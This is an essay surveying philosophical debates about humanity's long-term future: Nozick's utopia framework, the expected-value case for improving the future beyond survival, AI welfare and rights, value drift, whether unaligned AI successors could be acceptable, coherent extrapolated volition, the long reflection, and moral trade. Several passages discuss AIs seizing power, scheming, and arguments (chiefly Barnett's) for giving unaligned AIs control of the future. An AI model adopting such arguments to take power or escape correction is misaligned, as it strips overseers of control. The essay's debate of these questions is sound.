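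People don't need to agree on the best kind of life if they can live in different places. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Henry Ford, and doubts that one kind of life could be best for all of them. He asks the reader to imagine being able to create any world by thinking of it. Everyone in that world can do the same, so anyone who dislikes it can leave for a world of their own, and a tyrant would soon be alone. The only worlds that last are those whose members would all rather stay than move to any other they could imagine.

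Nobody can create worlds by thinking, so Nozick proposes a framework that comes close. A minimal state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and within it they can start whatever communities they like. A community can be much stricter than the state, and might ban private property or machines, as long as its members join freely and can leave. This framework allows great variety and doesn't require anyone to know beforehand which lives are good. If a community turns out badly, its members go elsewhere and others learn from the mistake.

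The right to leave a community is of little use to someone who can't afford to leave. Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, own almost everything in common. In the 1960s a colony in Manitoba expelled some members who had joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the property they had worked for, but the Supreme Court of Canada refused in 1970. An AI economy could solve this problem if each person had an income of her own that she kept wherever she went. Nozick would have objected to the taxes that paid for it, since he considered taxing people's earnings on a par with forced labour. He might have objected less to taxing what machines produce, though the tax would still fall on the machines' owners.

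Communities also have to be willing to let people in. In Nozick's imagined worlds, the others would want you to stay only if you added at least as much as you took. When machines do all the work, most people add nothing that a community needs economically. The rich could gather in one place and keep everybody else out, and every community would still have chosen freely. People would still have some reason to welcome newcomers, for company and friendship, but probably not many of them.

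Children don't choose where they grow up. Nozick saw this problem and thought that children must somehow learn what other lives are possible, but he also saw that a strict community might want to keep exactly that knowledge out. The US Supreme Court faced the problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), and let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas partly dissented, because the Court had based its decision on the parents' beliefs and hardly considered what the children wanted.

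AI could intensify this conflict. A sect could raise its children with AI tutors that never mention the outside world and patiently answer every doubt. If parents could also choose their children's preferences, as MacAskill thinks they might, the children would be free to leave but would never want to. The state could send every child an independent tutor, but some communities would call that an invasion, with some justification. The more education a framework requires, the fewer children are trapped in their communities, but the more alike those communities become.

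### Why survival may not be enough

Many people who care about the long-run future work mostly on preventing extinction. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series published by Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that making the future go well if humanity survives is at least as important, because people could survive and still make a future worth only a small part of what it could have been.

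The argument uses a simple formula. If s is the chance that humanity survives and v is the average value of the future if it does, then

expected value = s × v.

On this scale, extinction is worth 0 and the best future people could realistically reach is worth 1. A future is worth 0.1 if you would consider it exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction.

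Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the future if it survives would be worth 10 percent as much as the best possible future. The expected value is then 0.08. Making survival certain raises it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising the value of surviving from 10 to 30 percent, with the risk of extinction unchanged, brings it to 0.24, a gain of 0.16. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that preventing extinction adds little value when survivors can expect so poor a future. Raising the value of surviving to 100 percent would gain 0.72, which is 36 times the gain from eliminating the risk of extinction.

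By the same formula, extinction is the bigger problem when v is larger than s. Making survival certain gains (1 − s) × v, while making the future as good as possible gains s × (1 − v). Somebody who shares Kokotajlo's fears might put the chance of survival at 40 percent and the value of surviving at 60 percent of the best possible future. Certain survival would then gain 0.36 and a perfect future 0.16, so that person should worry about extinction first.

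The value of surviving is an average over possible futures, some of which may be worse than extinction. For example, it would be 0.10 if there were a 20 percent chance of a future worth 0.9, a 70 percent chance of one worth 0, and a 10 percent chance of one so full of suffering that it is worth −0.8. If the futures full of suffering were worth 0 instead, the average would rise to 0.18.

The average could be as low as 10 percent because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, a society can be admirable in most ways and still have one fault that ruins much of its value. Athenian citizens governed themselves but kept slaves. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them from factory farms, and later generations may consider that our worst fault. A future society could go wrong in how it treats digital minds, in what it does with other star systems, or in some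 way nobody has thought of. If a future's value is the product of five factors and each scores 0.7 out of 1, its value is only about 0.17 (0.7^5).

How good a future looks depends a lot on whether the factors that make it good multiply or add. The number of lives and the quality of each life multiply, since a million lives with zero value have zero total value. Other goods seem to add, so a society with dull art still has the value of its happy families. If five factors each score 0.7, multiplying them all gives about 0.17, but averaging three of them and multiplying the result by the other two gives about 0.34, twice as high. Later generations may also notice and correct their mistakes, which depends on whether people's values converge or they can at least compromise.

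People who think most survivable futures are good enough also reject the low number, but because they hold a bounded view of value. On an unbounded view, doubling the number of good lives always doubles the value, so a happy civilisation that never leaves Earth misses nearly all the value it could have had. On a bounded view, each additional good life adds less, and the total never passes some limit. Someone could think that 10 billion people living well for a million years would already be worth 90 percent of the best possible future. Survival then becomes the higher priority. If the best possible future is worth 1 and the chance of survival is 80 percent, making survival certain would raise expected value by 0.18, while perfecting the future would raise it by only 0.08.

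MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think a limit settles the matter. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe already holds a great deal of value elsewhere, then human actions move the total only a short way along the flat part of the curve. Any short stretch of the curve is nearly straight, so twice as many good lives here would still be about twice as good. Suffering is another difficulty. Suppose good things can add at most 1 to the total and bad things can subtract at most 1. A civilisation that spans a thousand galaxies could have one miserable life for every million happy ones and still reach both limits, so its value would be about zero.

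These replies work against some bounded views but not all. Someone can care about how things go for humanity without counting what happens in distant galaxies, and can let a vast number of happy lives outweigh a few bad ones. A person with both views has good reason to put survival first. She might also object to the scale itself. By the definition of existential catastrophe used here, a permanent future worth 10 percent of the best is a catastrophe even if everyone in it is delighted, which many people will find hard to believe.

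Somebody who can't decide between the views might average them. If she gives equal weight to a view on which survival is worth 10 percent of the best possible future and one on which it is worth 90, the average is 50. With an 80 percent chance of survival, improving the future could then add more value than making survival certain (0.40 against 0.10). But this assumes that a unit of value means the same thing on both views, and philosophers have no agreed way to check that.

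Even if the future could be much better, we may not know how to improve it. If we have an 80 percent chance of surviving and would then achieve 10 percent of the future's potential value, one extra percentage point of value is worth eight times as much as one extra point of survival. Work on survival is still the better choice if a point of survival is more than eight times as easy to gain. In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill accepts that the case for improving the future's value depends on what concrete actions are available, and warns that many of his proposals could prove misguided or even harmful. Some would take little effort. For example, a new space law could make any claim to resources beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. He thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, since few officials expect anyone to go there soon.

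Governments could also make new institutions temporary, as they did with Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which were easier for other countries to accept because they weren't final. Negotiations over permanent agreements opened after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. Intelsat shows that a temporary arrangement can help countries cooperate, but nobody can yet tell whether one would make the far future better.

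### If AI systems can fare well or badly

Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer or enjoy anything. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own that matter morally. If that happens, any standard for a good future will apply to many more beings, and people may be a small minority of them. For example, if 10 billion people each had a welfare of 8, on a scale where 0 is a life not worth having, and a trillion AI systems each had a welfare of −1, the total would be 80 billion minus 1,000 billion, or −920 billion. Judged by total welfare, that future would be terrible, even though every human in it would call it wonderful.

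Human abundance also looks different because it depends on AI systems working for nothing. Forethought suggests that AIs might have a right to decent treatment and an economic right to own themselves, so that people would have to pay them. Humans would then gain less from AI's work. But AIs with something to lose would have less reason to seize power, and the extra cost would slow the intelligence explosion a little. Like other restrictions on AI, such rights would probably need an international agreement, and Forethought expects compliance to be very hard to verify.

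Engineers might avoid the conflict by building AIs that love serving people. If welfare means getting what you want, those AIs would fare very well. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue against creating such cheerful servants, because a being with human-like worth should be able to see that its own interests count as much as its owner's. Someone who accepts their argument can't judge the life of an AI, or of a child in one of Nozick's strict communities, only by whether the AI or child is content.

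Self-government and equality also get harder. Giving every AI a vote would let whoever can afford the most copies win the election, but giving none a vote would leave the great majority of those who live under the law with no say in it. Digital minds might also get far more happiness than people do from the same amount of energy. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that enjoyed resources so much that maximising total happiness would mean giving it everything. He meant it as an objection to that goal, but Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2021) point out that engineers might be able to build something like it.

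The survival formula needs another term, because a world without people might still have positive or negative value. If r is the value of whatever replaces humanity, the expected value becomes s × v + (1 − s) × r. When s is 80 percent, v is 0.10 and r is 0.05, raising survival to 100 percent adds only 0.01 to the expected value, half as much as when r is zero. If the AIs that replaced people were miserable, r would be negative and survival would matter more. The formula leaves out whether successors should resemble us and the wrong done to the people who die.

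People might get AI rights wrong by mistreating a trillion minds that can suffer, or by giving up much of their wealth and power to machines that feel nothing. Forethought counts AI rights among the decisions that should come with an expiry date, because nobody yet has the wisdom to get them right. An expiry date would work well for a rule about who owns asteroids, but for AIs that can suffer, it would mean that their protection lapsed unless people voted to renew it.

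## Whether future people should share present values

People today value wealth, purpose, self-government, equality and variety. Their descendants, human or artificial, may care about other things, and may be delighted with a future that we would call a failure. Any change over time in what a population or its successors care about is usually called value drift. If values drift far enough, people could spend this century building a future that is good by their own standards and leave it to successors who don't value it. How much of a loss that would be depends partly on what causes the change.

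### Three routes to the same change

Suppose that most people in 2026 want a private life, but by 2126 hardly anyone does. People in 2126 let anyone read their messages and medical records, and they think their great-grandparents' secrecy was rather sad.

Future people might have given up privacy through argument and experience. A few towns try living openly. Illness becomes less shameful, fraud becomes rarer, and neighbours take less interest in each other's lives than people had feared. Other towns argue about it for years and then copy them, and a town where openness leads to blackmail returns to privacy.

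People could also have stopped valuing privacy through selection or by accident. If lenders gave better terms to families who share everything, those families would prosper and the rest would follow to keep up. Or hackers might publish everybody's messages in 2050, and children born afterwards would never learn to expect privacy. Finally, a government that finds secrets inconvenient could have imposed the change by having every child's AI tutor praise openness and treat wanting privacy as a sign of illness.

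A survey in 2126 would find people equally content in every case. But someone who values privacy today has a reason to trust the result only if argument and experience changed people's minds, because those people would have kept their privacy if openness had gone badly. The lenders' discounts and the government's tutors would have led people to give up privacy however valuable it was.

Values usually change through a mixture of argument and force. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 after decades of pamphlets and petitions, but also after a large uprising in Jamaica, and the British navy seized other countries' slave ships. Argument can also become a way of imposing values. An AI that knew which true facts would sway a particular person, and in what order to present them, might be able to talk her into almost anything.

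### Why accept strange descendants

Robin Hanson thinks that competition, chance and new technology have changed people's values far more than reasoning has. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says old people find changes such as new houses and gadgets perfectly reasonable, but see that the world has also changed "even apparently in its deepest values". Every generation so far has been followed by people it would have found strange, and he expects this to continue with or without AI. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz says Hanson treats the fear of AI as part of a wider fear of the future and of changing values. On this view, someone who fears what AIs will want in a thousand years should also fear what people will want by then.

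*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superhuman AI would kill everybody. Hanson summarises one of the book's main claims as that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. If so, it seems equally hard to predict what our descendants will want, because evolution shaped people too and our descendants will live in circumstances unlike any before. But most people still love their children and enjoy a joke after the move from small bands of hunters to cities of twenty million, and nobody has comparable evidence about AIs.

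Hanson has also called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants", in a 2023 article that the blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and criticises. Hanson argues that natural selection favours instincts that help one's descendants, even very different ones, so fighting AIs would be an evolutionary mistake. This isn't convincing, because selection led parents to care for children who carry their genes, whereas AIs inherit people's writing and none of their genes. Selection also favours male lions that kill a rival's cubs, so the fact that it favours a behaviour is not a reason for people to adopt it.

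A better argument for accepting change comes from history. In July 1826, the authorities in Valencia hanged a schoolteacher, Cayetano Ripoll, for heresy. At the time, slavery was legal in the British colonies and in half of the American states, and no country let women vote in national elections. If the people in charge that year had been able to make their values permanent, these practices might continue today, and most of us would probably approve of them. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) points out that practically every past society made enormous moral mistakes, and thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first exception.

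However, people in 1826 disagreed about values. Enslaved people didn't need to be persuaded that slavery was wrong, and Britain's Anti-Slavery Society had been founded in 1823. Much of the moral progress since then consists of the spread of values that some people already held. The example is therefore a strong argument against letting whoever holds power permanently set everyone's values, but a weaker one against trying to pass on any values at all.

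We also judge the changes since 1826 by the values they gave us. In an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of the changes that gave them their values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that nobody had steered the future towards kinder beings. He suggests asking whether the earlier people would approve if they understood everything that followed. Aristotle defended slavery, but if a good argument would have changed his mind, he would have defeated his own deeper aims by preventing abolition.

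Hanson can't easily use that defence, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. If he is right, the ancient Greeks might be horrified by us even after hearing our arguments, and we would be just as horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith asks why anyone should welcome that. He also suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks would be.

Hanson doesn't welcome every change. The podcast The Trajectory presents his warning that humanity is losing the adaptability that made earlier civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present order. His main requirement for a culture seems to be that it can last. That is a sensible minimum, since a culture that dies out can't preserve anything, but Carlsmith's locusts, which want only to grow and consume, would meet it easily.

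### Keeping what is already valuable

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose a city could replace its medieval centre with buildings that everyone agreed were slightly more beautiful. Someone who wants as much beauty as possible should support the demolition. Cohen thought this treats the old buildings as replaceable containers for beauty, when the buildings themselves are worth caring about. Similarly, parents don't want to exchange their daughter for a more gifted child.

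A large enough improvement can outweigh this bias. Cohen also didn't apply it to injustice, so he could say that abolishing slavery destroyed nothing worth keeping. The history of 1826 therefore counts against people who want to keep things merely because they are old, but not against Cohen's view.

Cohen gives people a reason to object to AIs replacing humanity, even with something somewhat better. But he defends existing things, and doesn't show that future people have to share our tastes. A society could look after its cathedrals and libraries without believing what the builders and writers believed. The bias would also protect new things once they exist. If conscious AIs have built a culture of their own by 2126, that culture will be an existing valuable thing, and Cohen's argument will count against replacing it with ours.

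Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, gives a different reason to care what later people do. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born. He thinks many activities would lose their point. A cancer researcher might stop work on a treatment that would take fifty years, and a historian might wonder who would read the next book. People manage to live with knowing they will die, so Scheffler concludes that in some ways the survival of strangers who don't exist yet matters more to them than their own survival.

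Nobody has tested these predictions about how people would feel. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, Hanson's co-host expects people in James's world to become less willing to help one another. Hanson doubts that much depends on this prediction. He thinks the interesting questions are how much we should value future generations and in what form.

Projects can survive a large change in values. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped around 1560 with the towers unfinished. A Protestant king of Prussia restarted the work in 1842, and many Germans contributed because they saw the cathedral as a monument to their nation. The founders, who wanted a shrine for the relics of the Three Kings, would have found a Protestant patron and a national monument strange. But the new builders followed the medieval plan for the front, and they finished in 1880. So Scheffler's argument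 gives us reason to want successors who share enough of our values to carry on some of what we started. They might not have to be human. An AI could finish the cancer research, though the researcher probably wouldn't consider that a success if there were no people left to cure.

### Is the present pace of change right?

Many people would dislike a world whose values never changed again, or one whose values changed completely every ten years. Under Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, which checks for attachment to the status quo, someone who thinks both slower and faster change would be bad needs to explain why the present pace is about right. Nobody chose that pace, and it has varied a lot. A peasant in 1200 could expect her granddaughter to share most of her opinions, but few grandmothers expect that today.

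There are good reasons to keep values from changing much faster than they do now. It takes about twenty years to find out how a new way of raising children turns out, so a society that changed its methods every five years would never learn from them. Very fast change also cuts people off from their own grandchildren. But these reasons don't show that the present pace is ideal.

Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who still prefer things as they are. Suppose medicine lets people live to 150, and old leaders stay in power so long that values change half as fast. A woman who dislikes the slowdown campaigns for term limits, which restore the former pace. Doctors then discover that the medicine has fatal side effects and stop using it. Because the term limits are still in place, values now change faster than ever. If she is happy to keep the limits, she never had a good reason to prefer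 the old pace. If she wants to repeal them to slow the change, she should be able to explain what the slower pace is good for.

She could also answer that pace is the wrong thing to argue about. She might want more change that comes from argument and experience, and less that comes from selection, accident or force. That position passes the test easily, because she can say whether more or less of each kind of change would be better, and doesn't have to claim that the present mixture is right.

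Bentham's Bulldog thinks that either somebody will lock in present values, much as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on every later society, or values will drift until they are alien to us. If they will drift anyway, strange values are no special objection to handing decisions to AIs, and he would rather the change come from careful reflection than from whichever values spread best. But people can keep some values stable and leave others open. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive. A society could, for example, protect free speech for a thousand years so that people could keep arguing about their other values.

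### Successors that are not human

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether people should ever be content to leave the universe to an AI that doesn't try to do what they want. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90 percent as much as one with aligned AI.

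Christiano distinguishes two easily confused properties, which *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* calls moral patienthood and moral desirability. An AI is a moral patient if it matters how we treat it. It is morally desirable if it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. For example, a cruel dictator should get an anaesthetic before an operation because he can feel pain, but nobody should give him an army. Christiano worries that people who rightly care about mistreated AIs will conclude that AIs should be in charge, especially once companies can train AIs to seem sympathetic.

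People who are optimistic about AI successors often think of them as children, who will spread through the galaxy and make strange art of their own. Christiano says it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxy and maximise something like profit, and it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything. He thinks neither comparison is accurate enough to settle the question.

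He does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he gives an example he admits is crazy. Engineers simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilisation, then show its members the real world and put them in charge. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would lose its own world but gain the world of another civilisation that had simulated it, and all would avoid the 10 percent risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would accept a new world and keep their old one, so the engineers should first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others. One critic replied that we understand alien societies so poorly that predicting their behaviour could be as hard as aligning AI.

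Christiano guessed that good successors could recover about a quarter of the expected value people would lose by building unaligned AI, but said that with more thought his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90 percent. He would still much rather build aligned AI, because people could hand over control later but might never get it back once they had.

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* goes further, calling it largely arbitrary to rank "human values" above "AI values". Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, would give unaligned AIs legal rights and some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values. In a longer essay, he argues that aligning AI with human wishes has no clear value under total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare, whoever enjoys it. Consciousness seems to have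 evolved separately in octopuses and people, so it may arise in any sophisticated mind. An AI that wants paperclips could get as much satisfaction from them as a man gets from an expensive watch. And people aren't utilitarians themselves, since most eat factory-farmed meat and few want to fill the universe with happy beings.

One reader of that essay replied with a toy model in which a million sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts. Humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, and gives each equal weight, so yours gets a thousandth of the total. If an unaligned AI draws its values at random from the same million, the expected share for yours is a millionth. The random draw therefore reduces your values' expected share by a factor of a thousand, whatever your values are.

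Barnett answered that each human generation also draws its values anew, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago. The reader replied that future people will share far more of our background than AIs will, including pleasure, pain and empathy. Both have a point. Suppose each generation keeps 99 percent of its parents' values and draws the rest at random. Half of the original values will be gone after 69 generations, or about 2,000 years, whereas an AI with random values would replace nearly all of them at once. Slow change might eventually take people just as far, but they would have many more chances to notice where they were going. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out that the worry about drifting values applies to free AIs as much as to people.

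In the model, an AI's values are random. Barnett doubts they would be, because developers train AIs on an enormous amount of human writing. But someone can understand a value without sharing it, as a good biographer of Stalin does, so we can't tell from the training data how much AIs would care about what we care about.

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an enemy because it is different. Companies will train AIs to fit into human jobs, but Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude from this that AIs will have human values. He also doubts that laws would protect people once AIs held most of the hard power. But he takes the worry about control seriously. If even human descendants would by default come to want things that are worthless to us, the reasons for controlling AIs' values are also reasons for controlling our descendants' values, which he finds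 uncomfortable.

Influencing who will exist is different from changing someone who already exists. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who only wants paperclips. If you divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. By the same reasoning, a company that trains an AI to be kind from the start may wrong nobody. But if it later retrains a conscious AI because it disliked the AI's opinions, it imposes a change on the AI, much as the government did with the children's tutors. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them.

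### What each side would insist on

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants successors to be conscious. For Barnett, consciousness is almost all that matters, although he notes that some utilitarian views require only preferences. Scheffler's researcher might accept an unconscious machine as an assistant but hardly as an heir. Consciousness is also the hardest feature to check, since a company could train an AI to talk movingly about feelings it doesn't have.

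Barnett and Christiano disagree more about kindness. Barnett thinks an AI that makes itself happy for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that makes another AI happy. A reader of his essay objects that beings who set out to create good lives could produce far more welfare from the same resources than ordinary economic activity. If they used 1 percent of all resources and got 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit as everyone else, they would produce about ten times as much welfare as the other 99 percent of resources (0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 0.99). If that is roughly right, whether a small share of our successors are kind could matter more than everything else about them, and Barnett would have a reason of his own to insist on kindness. Christiano already insists on it, since his simulated civilisation has to pass a test of whether it would treat strangers as it hopes they would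 treat it.

Kind successors could still make serious mistakes. Imagine one world with a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at a welfare of 2 each, and another with 100 billion people at 10 each. The first world is better by total welfare, at 2 trillion against 1 trillion. But some philosophers think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level. If that level is 5, the first world scores minus 3 trillion and the second plus 0.5 trillion. Successors can't work out which theory is right just by being kind. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants them to be open-minded as well, and would hand over important decisions only to AIs that change their values for good reasons and don't want to lock them in. He would also require evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and a record of good decisions when less was at stake. People who want to preserve present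 values also have a reason to want open-minded successors, who could still be persuaded to adopt those values.

Even if AIs had all three features, Cohen and Scheffler would also want them to keep something of ours. If humanity disappeared after everyone alive today had lived a long life, and the galaxy were full of conscious, kind and open-minded AIs who had never heard of human beings, Barnett would see little to regret. Cohen would still count humanity's disappearance as a loss, however well the AIs were doing.

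## Who should decide, and by what procedure

Barnett and Cohen will probably never agree about which successors humanity should want, but they might agree on a way to decide. If people don't choose a procedure, whoever builds the first superintelligence may decide for them. Forethought describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Engineers have to align the system with something, such as a written constitution or a chain of command. When the constitution is unclear or needs changing, someone must have the final say, most obviously the project's governing board. If the system then does nearly all the world's work, a board whose members may have joined to oversee a software company becomes something like a world government. The board would also decide whether to give up that power.

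### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that serves Fred's aim rather than obeying his words gives him box B. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to all of humanity and called it coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). According to the wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI predicts what people would choose if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together.

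"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes an AI that takes the minds of all living people as its input. Yudkowsky wanted to include everybody partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over who writes the AI. He asked readers what they would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do if they were building it. He argued that most readers would want those programmers to include all of humanity instead of imposing their own values, so readers should do the same. Animals, AI systems and people not yet born have no direct say, and count only if living people would care about them after learning more.

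To extrapolate someone's wishes, an AI has to change several things about her at once, and the changes can conflict. For example, a woman in a strict sect might wish she had fewer doubts. If the AI first makes her the person she wishes she were, she stops doubting and ignores whatever she learns afterwards. If it first gives her more knowledge, she may leave the sect and lose the wish. This problem doesn't arise if Fred wants a diamond and only needs to know where it is, because learning that doesn't change his aim.

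The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky thought preventing something should require less agreement than steering everyone towards a particular future. If people agreed on little except that nobody should be tortured, the AI would prevent torture and otherwise leave them alone. That result would be modest but not disastrous. It would be worse if the AI predicted the wishes wrongly, because the people whose wishes it carried out would be hypothetical and could not complain. Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the outcome beforehand and veto it, but that person would have trouble telling a mistaken future from a good but unfamiliar one.

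*AI 2040* revived the argument about CEV in 2026 by giving each person a share of the stars. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader doubted it was wise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was a war of ideas over the whole future. He argued that agreements to tolerate other people's religions have worked better than most other deals, and that settlers' dogmas would probably change within a few thousand years anyway.

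The cryptographer Wei Dai asked what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever. MacAskill's zealot, who makes himself unable to doubt, is a similar case. One person replied by suggesting a global rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up. That would help with someone who acts on impulse, but less with a believer who understands the alternatives and wants to be protected from them.

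One reader was dismayed that hardly anyone brings up coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in these conversations any more. A defender of the plan answered that he wanted something a fairly smart person could read in one paragraph and recognise as fair, and he had no such paragraph for CEV. Someone offered a one-sentence version in which the AI warns you whenever you would certainly later wish it had. This is easy to understand, but it covers only warnings, and CEV is also supposed to shape the world.

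The defender also suggested changing the recipe to answer a common objection, that a version of you who had thought for a thousand years might want things you find alien. The AI could ask what that older self would do to help you as you are now, instead of carrying out the older self's own wishes, and act only where many simulated versions gave the same answer. For example, an adult who could help her eight-year-old self might get her a dog and persuade her not to give up the piano, rather than give her an adult's life. This is an improvement, but the older self still decides what counts as help, so some of the alien wishes could affect what the AI does.

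### Waiting before deciding

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity postpone the decision. People would first make themselves safe from catastrophe, then enter a long reflection to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The reflection might take centuries and would draw on everyone's arguments and experience to reach a view good enough to act on. Most people could live their ordinary lives in the meantime.

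MacAskill's more recent idea, viatopia, is a state of society rather than a period. A society in viatopia is likely to reach a very good future, though nobody has yet decided what that future is. It would have a low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and most of its large choices still open. A student who can't decide between medicine and law is in a similar position, since she still knows she should pass her exams and stay out of debt.

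Ordinary legislation can keep some options open. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought recommends expiry dates for new laws and institutions. These could be set by the amount of computation done instead of by years, since AI systems that think a thousand times as fast as people could fit 20,000 years of argument into 20 calendar years. Governments could also agree now on rules that take effect later, such as restrictions on claiming resources in space that begin once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. Officials who think this will never happen would lose nothing by signing.

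An expiry date is dangerous, though, for a ban on irreversible acts. If a ban on claiming other star systems lapsed in 2060 because governments couldn't agree on whether to renew it, whoever sent ships first could claim those systems permanently. Such a ban should continue unless people agree to end it.

Someone would have to enforce the long reflection, because a single group that sent out its own space probes could end it for everybody. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, since people may have to lock in some institutions to keep values from being locked in. Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. He fears that a world government strong enough to enforce it would bring stagnation, and that those in charge might never agree to let the reflection end. This fits his wider worry about cultures that stop adapting.

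Hanson's objection is strong against an open-ended wait with a single enforcer. It matters less if governments ban only a few acts, such as settling other stars or writing constitutions that nobody can amend, and leave everything else free to change. But the list could grow, since creating a new kind of conscious mind is also irreversible if people can't undo it without killing someone.

Even a long, free and peaceful discussion might not lead people to agree on moral questions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement doesn't show that they would still agree after much more of it.

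People also agree today partly because the same things are useful for many different aims. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want will both build hospitals. With enough technology, the first might aim for a state of bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might consider that nearly worthless.

Forethought argues that moral agreement is doubtful whether or not moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, they may be so strange that people ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If they don't, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who both came to believe in maximising happiness would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

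People might not want to act on the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. For example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after a million years of thought, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

Waiting could still help, because many moral disputes depend on facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they predict different effects on the elderly. Reflection could settle those disputes, and could reveal mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. But someone who supports the long reflection because she expects everyone to end up agreeing with her is taking a large risk.

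### Trading with people who want something else

People who never agree on values can still make deals. Forethought thinks that if very good futures are hard to reach, such deals are the most likely way to reach one, but only under the right conditions. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1 percent of what it could be. After considering the arguments about agreement and trade, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent.

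In moral trade, groups with different values exchange resources, each giving up things it values little for things it values more. Each group prefers the resulting division to what it had, and the groups don't need to agree on what is good.

Suppose the Homebodies own 90 percent of the Milky Way and 90 percent of all the other galaxies within reach, and the Expanders own the remaining 10 percent of each. The Homebodies want human life to flourish close to home. On a scale of 100, they give the whole Milky Way 90 points and all the other galaxies together 10. The Expanders want as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, so they give the other galaxies 90 points and the Milky Way 10. The Homebodies offer to trade half of the other galaxies for the Expanders' tenth of the Milky Way.

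| | Value to the Homebodies | Value to the Expanders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No deal** | 90 | 10 |
| **They make the exchange** | 94 | 54 |
| **The Homebodies make a threat and the Expanders give in** | 100 | 0 |
| **The Expanders refuse and the Homebodies carry out the threat** | 93 | −6 |

Both groups gain from the exchange, and the Expanders get more than half of what they want even though they started with a tenth of the resources.

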